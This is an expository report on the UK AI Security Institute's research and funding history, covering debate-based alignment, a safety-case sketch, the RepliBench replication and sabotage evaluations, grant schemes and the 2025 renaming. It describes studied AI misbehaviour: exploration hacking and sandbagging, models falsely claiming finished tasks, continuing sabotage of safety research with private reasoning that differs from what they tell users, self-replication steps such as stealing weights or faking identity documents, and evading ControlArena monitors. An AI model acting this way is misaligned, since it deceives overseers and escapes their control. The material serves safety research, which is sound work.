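The original scheme had a serious weakness, because the honest player might need an impossibly long time to work out its case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed new rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, under which the honest player needs only a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest one with far more computing power. All three worked at Google DeepMind when they wrote the paper, which is dated 27 November 2023, and Irving left the following month. The same three published another version of debate in 2025, when Irving was at the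 institute, and he and five others followed it with *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). Irving therefore continued his research on debate at the institute, although he had expected to leave technical research behind.

### A safety case taken step by step

In May 2025 four researchers at the institute, including Irving, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the first detailed sketch of a safety case that relies on alignment. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger they examine is sabotage, for example an agent that fakes its results and so misleads the people trying to make the next model safe.

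The top claim is that the agent is honest enough not to cause unacceptable harm in this setting, where "honest" means giving correct answers. It rests on four others:

1. The company has trained the agent to debate well. This requires that good players can exist with a realistic amount of computing power, that training has settled down, and that it has settled on the best strategies available. A proof would support the first of these sub-claims and levelling scores the second. There is a large gap in the third, because a model might avoid trying its best arguments during training so that the training doesn't reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule it out.

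2. An agent that debates well gives correct answers. Nobody can check the hardest answers directly, so the argument goes through an imaginary procedure in which human judges, or simulations of them, consider every possible argument and counterargument. Debate must reach nearly the same verdicts as this procedure, and the verdicts must nearly always be true. A proof could support the first sub-claim, and trials in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known, could help with the second. But a dishonest debater might win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Judges may also share the same biases. And small errors along the way could change the final verdict, a problem for which the sketch leaves the evidence box empty.

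3. The agent stays honest once it is at work. The company would keep judging its actions by debate and retraining it. This is the simplest of the four claims to support, but it works only where a few mistakes do little damage.

4. A few mistakes do little damage here. Sabotaging a paper without anyone noticing would take some minimum number of bad actions, and the agent makes too few errors to reach it. With invented numbers, an agent that took 2,000 actions and got 1 per cent of them wrong would make about 20 errors. If sabotage needed 100, it would fall well short. The agent might still mislead people with statements that are technically true, or find a way to coordinate with copies of itself in later runs.

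Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The gaps are the useful part for a research director, because each is a problem someone could work on. Earlier sketches relied on test results, which the institute was well equipped to produce. This sketch was the first to rely mainly on theory about how training works, and Irving specialised in theory.

### The alignment team's agenda

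The sketch by Buhl and colleagues became the basis for the alignment part of the institute's research agenda, which came out the same week. The team's post, *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025), describes a plan to break alignment proposals into safety-case sketches, find the gaps, and pay specialists from other fields, such as complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists, to fill them. The team thought that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. The plan led to the Alignment Project, the institute's grant scheme.

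The team chose to start with honesty because a dishonest system could hide whatever people most needed to know about it. It also chose to look for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a training method will meet a stated standard given enough data, time and computing power. Some of the open problems are experimental, such as testing debate with human participants, or deliberately training a model to underperform during training and then trying to detect it. Others are purely mathematical, including the question of when a long chain of reasoning still holds despite small errors.

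A commenter on the post did not expect debate to work, but thought many of these problems were worth solving anyway. The commenter also pointed out that other researchers might have started elsewhere, for example by asking how a system should learn from human feedback, an approach the commenter associated with the Alignment Research Center. Recruits from the safety community do not all want the same research. If the institute had hired someone from that centre instead of Irving, it might well still have had an alignment team, but with a different agenda.

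### Tests of replication and sabotage

The institute has also tested directly for loss of control, where Irving's influence is less obvious. AISI's *RepliBench*, from April 2025, measures whether an AI agent could copy itself across the internet. The researchers worked backwards from that outcome to four abilities the agent would need: getting hold of its own weights, installing itself on other machines, acquiring money or computing power, and continuing to run without people regaining control.

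They then built 20 families of tasks. In one, the agent has to open an account with a cloud computing provider. In another, it has to produce a selfie and a matching fake identity document to fool a bank's checks. The academic paper, also called *RepliBench*, counts 86 tasks, while the institute's announcement gives both 65 and 86. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9.

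No model passed the identity check, and the models struggled to set up lasting copies. Some reported finishing tasks they had not begun, or refused after noticing that the setting was simulated, so the scores may understate what they could do. The researchers concluded that these early-2025 models could not yet replicate on their own but were improving quickly. The finding provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

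RepliBench is weak evidence for the staffing explanation. The founding paper had already listed autonomous replication as something to test, and ARC Evals had tested for it in 2023. The working-backwards method adapts fault tree analysis, which AISI's *Our Research Agenda* traces to industries such as nuclear power and aviation. An engineer with no interest in alignment theory could have designed something similar from the same instructions.

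The sabotage tests are closer to the debate sketch. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four of Anthropic's Claude models the role of research agents inside an AI company, much like the agent in the sketch. The 297 scenarios differed in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether it threatened the model's own future. AI graders and human reviewers found no case in which a model had started sabotage unprompted.

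In a second experiment, each model took over a partly finished job whose record of earlier reasoning and actions showed an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, its private reasoning differed from what it told the user 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

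AISI urged caution about these results because all four models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked. A model may also never inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt in practice, although this could happen where several models work on the same task. Irving is not among the paper's five authors, and the institute ran the tests as part of a collaboration with Anthropic. Almost any research director would have had a reason to do this work if a company wanted an outside check on its unreleased models.

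### What other staff might have done

Ministers had not asked for an alignment programme, but the founding paper committed the institute to foundational research as well as tests, so Irving did not have to stretch its remit to include one. However, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted the institute to concentrate on research that others neglected, and debate was a rather poor fit because researchers at Google DeepMind were already working on it.

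Hogarth may have wanted the institute to do alignment research. When he announced Irving's appointment, he wrote that the institute would now "look beyond evaluations", and in 2023 he had publicly called for more research on alignment. If he chose Irving for that reason, he deserves part of the credit, as do the ministers who appointed him chair. But the whiteboard story suggests that any such wish was still vague. Neither Hogarth nor the ministers seem to have specified debate, and theorems about debate have little obvious use for a security agency.

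Companies' plans explain more of the safety-case work. By August 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said that they might use something like safety cases for their most capable models. A government body that tested those models would sooner or later have needed staff who could read such documents and find the mistakes in them. Some work on safety cases was therefore likely with or without Irving. (Company interest is not a fully separate cause, though, because the firms' safety teams belonged to the same community as the recruits.)

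Staff with different backgrounds would probably have changed the content of the work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the institute's safety-case sketches from the standpoint of established safety engineering, where a safety case accompanies a system through its whole life so that engineers keep looking for hazards and ways to reduce them. According to the paper, the AI versions are mostly arguments, made after development, that a model lacks dangerous abilities. It also finds that several of the institute's sketches built directly on the framework of Clymer and colleagues.

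*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) gives some idea of what the institute might have studied with different staff. Its examples include clinical diagnosis and driving on open roads, where AI is taking over decisions that people used to supervise. If the institute had asked aviation or medical-device engineers to develop safety cases for AI, they might have written more about hospitals and cars and less about models that deceive their trainers. The institute's remit for advanced AI would still have directed some of their work towards loss of control. Even so, people with different training used "safety case" to mean quite different things, which is about the closest evidence available on how other staff would have changed the institute's research.

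Other countries' institutes are harder to compare. Japan's announced that it would do no research of its own, and the American centre now concentrates on misuse, but both had different instructions from Britain's. The Australian AI Safety Institute never employed Irving but has taken up his subject, debate, after the British institute spent two years developing it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian institute, with money from the country's industry department. Its references include six works on debate that Irving wrote or co-wrote, and the British and Australian institutes had agreed in May 2026 to share research findings.

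By 2026 the British programme also depended less on Irving. AISI lists alignment and AI control among its research areas. Irving announced that year that he was leaving to start a non-profit for alignment research, though he would stay on as an adviser. Events had also made misbehaving models harder for any testing body to ignore. AISI reported that during one of its own cyber tests, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

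An institute with the same remit but no recruits from the safety community would probably still have tested for replication at about the same time. It would have taken up safety cases somewhat later, in a form closer to ordinary engineering, and started sabotage tests by 2026. It seems much less likely to have employed people to prove theorems about debate.

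## What the UK institute's grant schemes paid for

UK AISI has also paid outside researchers through three grant schemes since 2024. The first funded research on protecting society from AI failures, and the last, by far the largest, funds alignment research. None of the three had bias or discrimination as a separate topic.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
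| Dates | Announced May 2024, opened October 2024 | Opened March 2025, closed August 2025 | Opened July 2025 |
| Budget | £8.5 million, including £4 million for the first phase | £5 million | Over £15 million at launch, over £27 million by February 2026 |
| Largest grant | £200,000 | £200,000 | Normally £1 million |
| Stated scope | How society and its infrastructure can cope with AI over the next two to five years | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience | Preventing harm from misaligned AI systems |
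| Awards | 20, announced April 2025 | The institute's grants page gives no number | 60, announced February 2026 |
| Partners | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, the national research funder) and the Alan Turing Institute, for delivery | None named | Companies, philanthropies, investors and public bodies in three countries |

### Systemic safety

Donelan announced the Systemic Safety Grants at an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* presented them as a way to broaden the institute's remit, which had centred on testing models. Labour took office that July, and the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the scheme. He opened the first phase in October, leaving £4.5 million of the £8.5 million for later phases, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

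The guidance for applicants, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), uses misinformation to explain what "systemic" means. A project that helped people recognise trustworthy content would qualify, but one to make a model's answers more accurate would not. The institute was also less interested in very advanced abilities that might be more than five years away, which include much of what worries the safety community.

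Yet one of the scheme's two leaders, Shahar Avin, came from that community. He was on secondment from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group at Cambridge. The other leader was Summerfield, the neuroscientist in charge of societal impacts. Having a specialist in catastrophic risk as a leader evidently didn't limit the scheme to research on catastrophe. Avin's interests may still have had some effect, since the guidance includes several questions about AI agents, such as how "situational awareness and self-modification" might change the way they interact.

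Outsiders did most of the reviewing. In *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, the AI Safety Institute promised that nobody from the institute or UKRI would assess proposals at the first stage, but said it would make the final choice itself. More than 150 reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, according to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed the 82, and the institute picked 20.

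The announcement gives the projects' titles and a short account of their themes. On that evidence, they divide roughly like this:

- **AI failures at work and in public services (10 projects).** One, from the Health and Safety Executive's research centre, is about AI in high-hazard industries. Another, led by Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London, is about risks in the workplace. Others deal with hospitals, courts and driverless cars.
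- **The behaviour of AI agents (5).** Three are about how agents compete or cooperate with one another, and one is about agents that operate a computer. These four border on loss of control. The fifth, an Oxford project on how AI systems should make hard choices, is the only one that is plainly alignment research.
- **Social harms (4).** Two are about false information, including a Turing Institute project on disinformation that could cause public disorder after a security incident. The other two are about privacy, in smart wearable devices and in AI that can work out where someone took a photograph.
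- **Security (1).** A team at Imperial College London proposed a way to run AI models while keeping data confidential.

None of the 20 titles mentions bias, discrimination or consumer protection, though the projects on judges, local government and investment advice might touch on them. Applicants could have proposed such work, because the guidance mentioned unfair pricing by financial firms and biases in transport and the emergency services. Perhaps few did, since someone who studies discrimination may not think of applying to an AI safety institute for funding. Reviewers may also have ranked those proposals low, or the institute may have rejected them in the final selection. The institute had planned to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025 but announced them in April, after its change of name, so the new emphasis on security could have affected the final choice. It is hard to tell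 which of these happened without the list of rejected applications.

The institute had intended to use the results to choose larger projects for a second phase. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page later listed the application window as closed and did not mention another.

### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* tied the money to national security and gave misuse as the leading example. But Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists four subjects, and two of them, control and alignment, are about loss of control. The other two are safeguards, which are mainly about misuse, and societal resilience, which continues the theme of the first scheme. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said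 in the announcement that alignment and human oversight were two of the main open questions in technical AI safety.

Staff were more closely involved this time. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a "research sponsor" at the institute to refine the proposal before the final assessment. After three months and more than a hundred applications, the institute also revised its priorities to match its own research agenda more closely, according to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The researchers who had written that agenda therefore directly influenced what outsiders could get money for.

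It is less clear how the money was divided, because the institute's grants page doesn't list the winners. The four subjects therefore show only what the fund invited. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, gives a closing date of 1 August 2025. By then the institute had a much larger scheme open.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project began on 30 July 2025 and grew out of the alignment team's research plan. It offered grants of up to £1 million, five times the limit in the earlier schemes, and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon (UK government, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

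According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects had to address either how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, or how to design a system that doesn't try. Both problems concern loss of control, so all 60 awards fall in that family, and the scope leaves no obvious place for a study of discrimination or consumer harm.

In its call for proposals, the institute described some areas in more detail than others, and said that much of the difference came from what its staff and their collaborators had already worked on. This is unusually direct evidence that researchers' earlier interests shaped the call. But the institute also said that more detail did not mean greater importance, and that it would consider projects outside the list.

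More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, after which expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them. It picked out three of the winners as examples:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The designers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims.
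- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. One of their questions is how designers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Developers currently find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on, and this might make it easier to steer models towards safer ones.

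The institute could fund people outside the safety community, as it did with the economists, and still have them study the community's subject. Counting grantees' backgrounds would therefore understate the influence of whoever chose the subject.

Bengio was also one of the project's seven advisers, though the institute does not list the advisers among those who assessed proposals. Another adviser, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, a former partner of the Taskforce. Most of the others are academics in computer science or psychology. The AI Security Institute published statements in which two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the search for provable guarantees. The alignment team had already chosen that approach in May, so the two academics' support is weak evidence that the advisers set the direction.

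### The outside money

The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. They also included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and two British public funders, UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian AI Safety Institute and several other funders had joined by February 2026, when the total rose by £12 million.

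OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million fund, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcements do not give the British government's own share or make clear whether the total includes Amazon's credits. If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was about £450,000, compared with at most £200,000 in the first scheme, but some of that difference may come from non-government money.

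Some partners seem to have paid for researchers in their own countries. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, reported that the Canadian safety institute's research programme at CIFAR was funding two of Amii's researchers' projects. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the programme awarded only C$2.4 million across 12 projects in 2025, so Canada's contribution was probably a small part of the total.

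OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection process and only allowed the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support this, since the alignment team published its plans in May 2025 and the fund opened in July with its scope settled, months before OpenAI joined. Anthropic and the other founding backers could have had more influence, but alignment was already among the Challenge Fund's subjects in March.

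Outside money could still have affected how much the institute did on alignment compared with other subjects. A research director who knows that companies and foundations will add to a public fund for alignment has a good reason to propose one. The institute had named no such funders for its work on hospitals and workplaces. Recruits from company alignment teams may also have made those partners easier to find, in which case the money was partly an effect of staffing. (The arrangement raises a separate question about independence, since the institute tests models from some of the companies that paid into the fund.)

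Even at its original size, the fund was large for this field. It opened with £15 million, or about $20 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

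### Why alignment got the most

An institute may use grants to get others to do work it can't do itself. That fits the first scheme, whose stated purpose was to extend the institute's activities. It explains the Alignment Project less fully, because the institute already had an alignment team when it put its largest grant fund into the same subject. Irving argued for the fund on the grounds that the whole field had too few resources. The shortage existed, but seeing it as the most urgent one to address depended on a particular view of AI risk.

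UKRI's programmes on responsible AI and the government's Fairness Innovation Challenge also funded bias research, so officials could reasonably have left the subject to them. Such a division of labour would explain the lack of bias projects fairly well, but not why the institute chose alignment over, say, a second round of grants on AI failures in hospitals.

Ministers' priorities do not explain the order of the schemes well. Sunak's government had put loss of control into the institute's founding paper, but the grants it announced were for society's resilience. Alignment received far more funding under Labour ministers, who spoke mainly of growth and security. Kyle endorsed the alignment work as central to the institute's work of "safeguarding our national security", but he seems to have accepted a subject that the institute brought to him, since the team's plan came first. Ministers' interest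 in security better explains the Challenge Fund, though half of its subjects concerned loss of control.

The fund came after both Irving's arrival and the alignment team's agenda, which supports the staffing explanation, but only moderately. AI systems were also becoming more capable over the same period, which could have made alignment look more urgent to any technical adviser. Hogarth's long-standing interest in the subject may have contributed too. With other researchers, the institute might well have included some alignment work in the Challenge Fund, but it would have been much less likely to set up a separate £15 million fund with a list of questions that began with theory.

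When the government announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute's website for *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Irving announced his departure the same year. Under the staffing explanation, the scheme might lose momentum without him, but the institute may also have spent the money it had.

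## The UK institute's change from safety to security in 2025

In February 2025, seven months after Labour took office, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and described its job mainly in terms of crime and national security. Its work on loss of control did not shrink. Hogarth, Leung, Irving and Summerfield, who had all joined under Sunak, still held senior posts, so the staff's backgrounds may explain this. But Kyle was also worried about loss of control, so ministers' priorities could explain it too.

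### What Kyle announced

Kyle announced the change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's researchers studied the most serious risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the possibility that AI could undermine human control, and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He also reported that in 2024 models had for the first time reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards.

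In the department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but the department also wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The two claims are hard to reconcile. Hogarth supported Kyle's claim, saying that the focus had been on security "from the start".

Ten days later, Kyle argued in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". In a letter of the same date to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, he wrote more bluntly that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", because other programmes in his department dealt with them (Kyle, 2025).

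The practical changes were modest. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes. It would also collaborate with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were freely available. Earlier in the Munich speech, he had mentioned the recent surprise over DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

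The letter ended on a subject that the new name didn't suggest. Citing the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio had led, Kyle warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He had gone further in his Munich speech, which began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He said that losing control of advanced AI, and especially of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), "would be catastrophic".

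### Whether bias had ever been part of the job

Sunak's launch speech and the founding paper both included societal impacts in the institute's remit, but its first published test results left them out. Kyle's use of "always" was therefore wrong about the institute's instructions but closer to the truth about its work.

The founding paper also gives Hogarth's version some support. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments could test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. That was a reason for the state to do some of the testing itself, but it did not rule out work on bias.

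If the institute was already doing less work on bias by February 2025, Kyle did not cause that change, and the researchers' skills and interests remain a plausible cause. But Kyle had a reason to exaggerate how little had changed, since he would then have less to defend.

Critics treated the change as a real cut. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. He objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the UK institute's scope after committing to tackle such harms there, and said it was unclear whether anyone else had a plan to do so. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation,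 called the move "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that if the government ignored what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would decide alone.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, focused its objection instead on the defence partnership. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that commercial AI models have security weaknesses that make them risky for military use.

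The government replied that the work would stay the same and that other programmes in the department were handling bias. Emran Mian had given MPs the same division-of-labour explanation 15 months earlier. Two governments therefore defended the gap in the same way, but their explanation answers Birtwistle only if those other programmes were doing comparable work.

### The research agenda of May 2025

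Three months after the renaming, the institute published a research agenda with 11 areas. They match the four priorities of 2023 roughly as follows:

| Priority in 2023 | Areas in May 2025 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse | Crime became a separate area |
| Societal impacts | Societal resilience, human influence | Bias and discrimination disappeared |
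| System safety and security | Safeguard analysis | Little |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems, control, alignment | One priority became three areas |
| None | Science of evaluations, capabilities post-training | Methods for testing of every kind |

By this count, four areas concern misuse and its prevention, three concern loss of control and two concern social harms. The agenda doesn't give staff numbers or budgets for each area, so the count shows only which subjects the institute was willing to be publicly associated with.

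Nothing in the agenda is about discrimination. The closest thing is a plan to study whether AI can deceive some groups of people more easily than others. Privacy is no longer among the priorities either. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, found that the institute had also removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public material. But Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* goes too far in concluding that the British and American bodies now "focus only on security risks", because the British agenda introduced societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. This covers overreliance on AI, disruption of the labour market, unreliable outputs that damage health, and market instability caused by many AI agents trading with one another, and some of these are consumer protection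 issues.

Criminal misuse was the clearest addition to the institute's agenda. AISI says that in one of the criminal misuse team's first tests, researchers worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle money from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded the requests many times and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The test measured little beyond whether models would help, since a model could comply without giving a criminal any new information. The team therefore planned studies comparing models' help with what people could find through an internet search. The minister's influence is easy to see here, because he announced the team in February and it had its own part of the agenda by May.

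The work on loss of control became more detailed. The autonomous systems team planned to study "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. It wanted to test for three forms:

- The model misbehaves so rarely that a small test is likely to miss it.
- It waits for evidence that the date is later than the tests before release.
- It recognises that it is being tested and holds back.

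The control team had built ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces that closely resemble an AI company's code and computer systems. Researchers give a model an ordinary task and a hidden hostile one, such as stealing model weights or sabotaging safety research, and test whether the monitoring catches the hostile one. The alignment team aimed to keep AI honest as it developed "past AGI to superintelligence". That aim has little to do with fraud and cyber crime, so civil servants would not have added it to the agenda just to match the institute's new name.

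Work on human influence also survived. The team ran laboratory studies of persuasion, of people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and of AI that steers users without their noticing. In one study, a detective chats with another player, who may be lying, and tries to work out that player's gender. A person or a chatbot can play either role. AISI justified the study partly by calling such deception "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". It thus gave research that began under societal impacts a second justification, based on the safety community's main concern.

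### Why the name changed when it did

The renaming came a few days after a summit in Paris at which Britain moved closer to the United States on AI. Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. According to The Independent, the British government thought the text lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and avoided harder questions about national safety. Axios reported the new name before Kyle's speech and linked it to the Trump administration's retreat from safety as a goal. Rachovitsa also sees the change as part of a British turn towards American priorities.

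Kyle explained the change differently. He told Parliament that the new name matched what the public would expect of such a body, and that abilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He also argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it, which tied the institute to Labour's plans for economic growth. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

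Vance's speech is very unlikely to have prompted the plan, since ministers must have needed more than a few days to arrange a joint team with the Home Office. A wish to stay close to the new administration could still have affected its wording and timing, but explains the research agenda less well. A government that wanted only to please Vance would have had little reason to warn of catastrophic loss of control that same week. Alignment research also had some support in Washington by the summer. When Kyle backed the Alignment Project in July, Transformer noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier.

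### The institute's leaders since the renaming

In autumn 2025 Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, took a more senior post in the department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, had replaced him, and said the choice seemed to cement the focus on national security. Liz Kendall had also just replaced Kyle. An intelligence official now led the institute, while Leung and Irving, who came from the safety community, ran much of the technical work.

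If security agencies wanted to confine the institute to misuse, Beaumont's time as interim director was their opportunity. Yet in April 2026 the institute published its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research and a paper on sycophancy, models' habit of telling users what they want to hear. The New York Times reported the following month that researchers were also studying whether models notice tests and change their behaviour. Beaumont named AI's mimicry of human behaviour as a major fear. One wouldn't expect an interim director to sharply change a research programme already under way in less than a year, but his time there doesn't support the strongest form of the security explanation.

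Most of these leaders have since left or changed jobs. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ. At the end of November 2026 the leading posts stood like this:

- **Director:** Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI.
- **Chief strategy officer:** Nate Burnikell. According to the government's profile, *Nate Burnikell*, this career civil servant was head of safety in the 2023 Taskforce and later set the institute's research strategy. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes both as the institute's directors.
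- **Vice-chair:** Jade Leung, who stepped back from her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September. The Cabinet Office announcement did not name a successor in that post.
- **Chair and research director:** Ian Hogarth and Chris Summerfield held these posts in mid-2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page, and both appear to have stayed.

Irving is no longer chief scientist. In June the institute advertised for a chief research officer to lead it jointly with the director and shape its technical strategy, according to its *Chief Research Officer* notice. The government has abolished the institute's former department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office on the web page *AI Security Institute*.

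Leung left her full-time post because of personal circumstances and Irving left for family reasons, so neither departure is evidence of a disagreement over the agenda. But *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), which announces Irving's new non-profit, names two members of the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, among its founders and says that more of the team are joining. These departures will be a stronger test of the staffing explanation than the renaming was. It is too early to tell after only a few months, but if alignment research depended on these people, the institute should do noticeably less of it from 2027, unless the new leaders recruit others like them.

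### Why the work on loss of control survived

The renaming does not show whether the staff or the minister had more influence over the institute's work on loss of control, because they largely agreed about it. Kyle had publicly called loss of control catastrophic, so researchers who kept studying it were not defying him.

Kyle's source was a report led by Bengio, who also sat on the institute's advisory board, and Rachovitsa notes that Kyle's own department had helped to produce it. Staff at the institute probably briefed him as well. The safety community may therefore have influenced both the researchers' agenda and the minister who approved it. But a scientific report persuading a minister is a different cause from a research director choosing familiar problems, because the report would have existed whoever worked at the institute.

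More capable models also made the subject harder to drop. Kyle expected new risks from AI agents that work with little human instruction. Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that no developer had defences against models escaping human control when the institute began its control research, and that OpenAI and Anthropic now monitor their models for attempts to escape it. This gave a government tester actual defences to examine. But rising capability can't be the whole explanation, because the American centre faced the same models and now lists only misuse among its priorities.

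The survival of human influence may be better evidence that staff can keep a subject going. Kyle's letter did not mention persuasion or emotional attachment to chatbots, and his remarks about freedom of speech could have discouraged anyone from studying political opinion. The research continued, and Summerfield, who had come from outside the safety community to lead this kind of work, was still a research director more than a year later. (Security agencies have their own interest in foreign influence campaigns, so they may have wanted some of this work too.)

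If Kyle had made the same speech to an institute of consumer-protection specialists and statisticians, he would probably still have got tests of autonomous systems, because he asked for research on human control, but probably not plans for keeping a superintelligence honest. Dropping bias as a research topic would have been harder. Because few people at the actual institute were studying discrimination, Kyle could tell Parliament that the team had always worked on other things. If a dozen researchers had been studying it, he would have had to close down their work and defend the decision.

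## Where government testing for bias and social harm went

Kyle defended the AI Security Institute's neglect of bias by pointing to two other programmes in his department. If their work was comparable to the institute's own, we can infer little about the institute's staff from the gap in its agenda, because others in government were covering the subject. But one programme was a small grant scheme that ended the following month, and the other left most of the testing to companies.

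### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

Before the Taskforce existed, the government's main body for AI ethics was the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which later became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. It was a partner in the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to find and reduce discrimination by AI systems. The competition opened on 16 October 2023, according to Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge*. That was ten days before Sunak announced the safety institute, so the timing is consistent with the division-of-labour explanation.

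The Fairness Innovation Challenge was small. The Open University (2024), one of the winners, reported that four of 75 proposals got funding. The four shared a little over £465,000, according to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). That is about the size of an average grant from AISI's Alignment Project, and 0.7 per cent of AISI's £66 million budget for a single year.

Three of the projects examined specialised systems:

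- **Students.** The Open University studied its own software for predicting which students need help, which covers more than 200,000 people. It found varying amounts of gender and disability bias from one course module to another.
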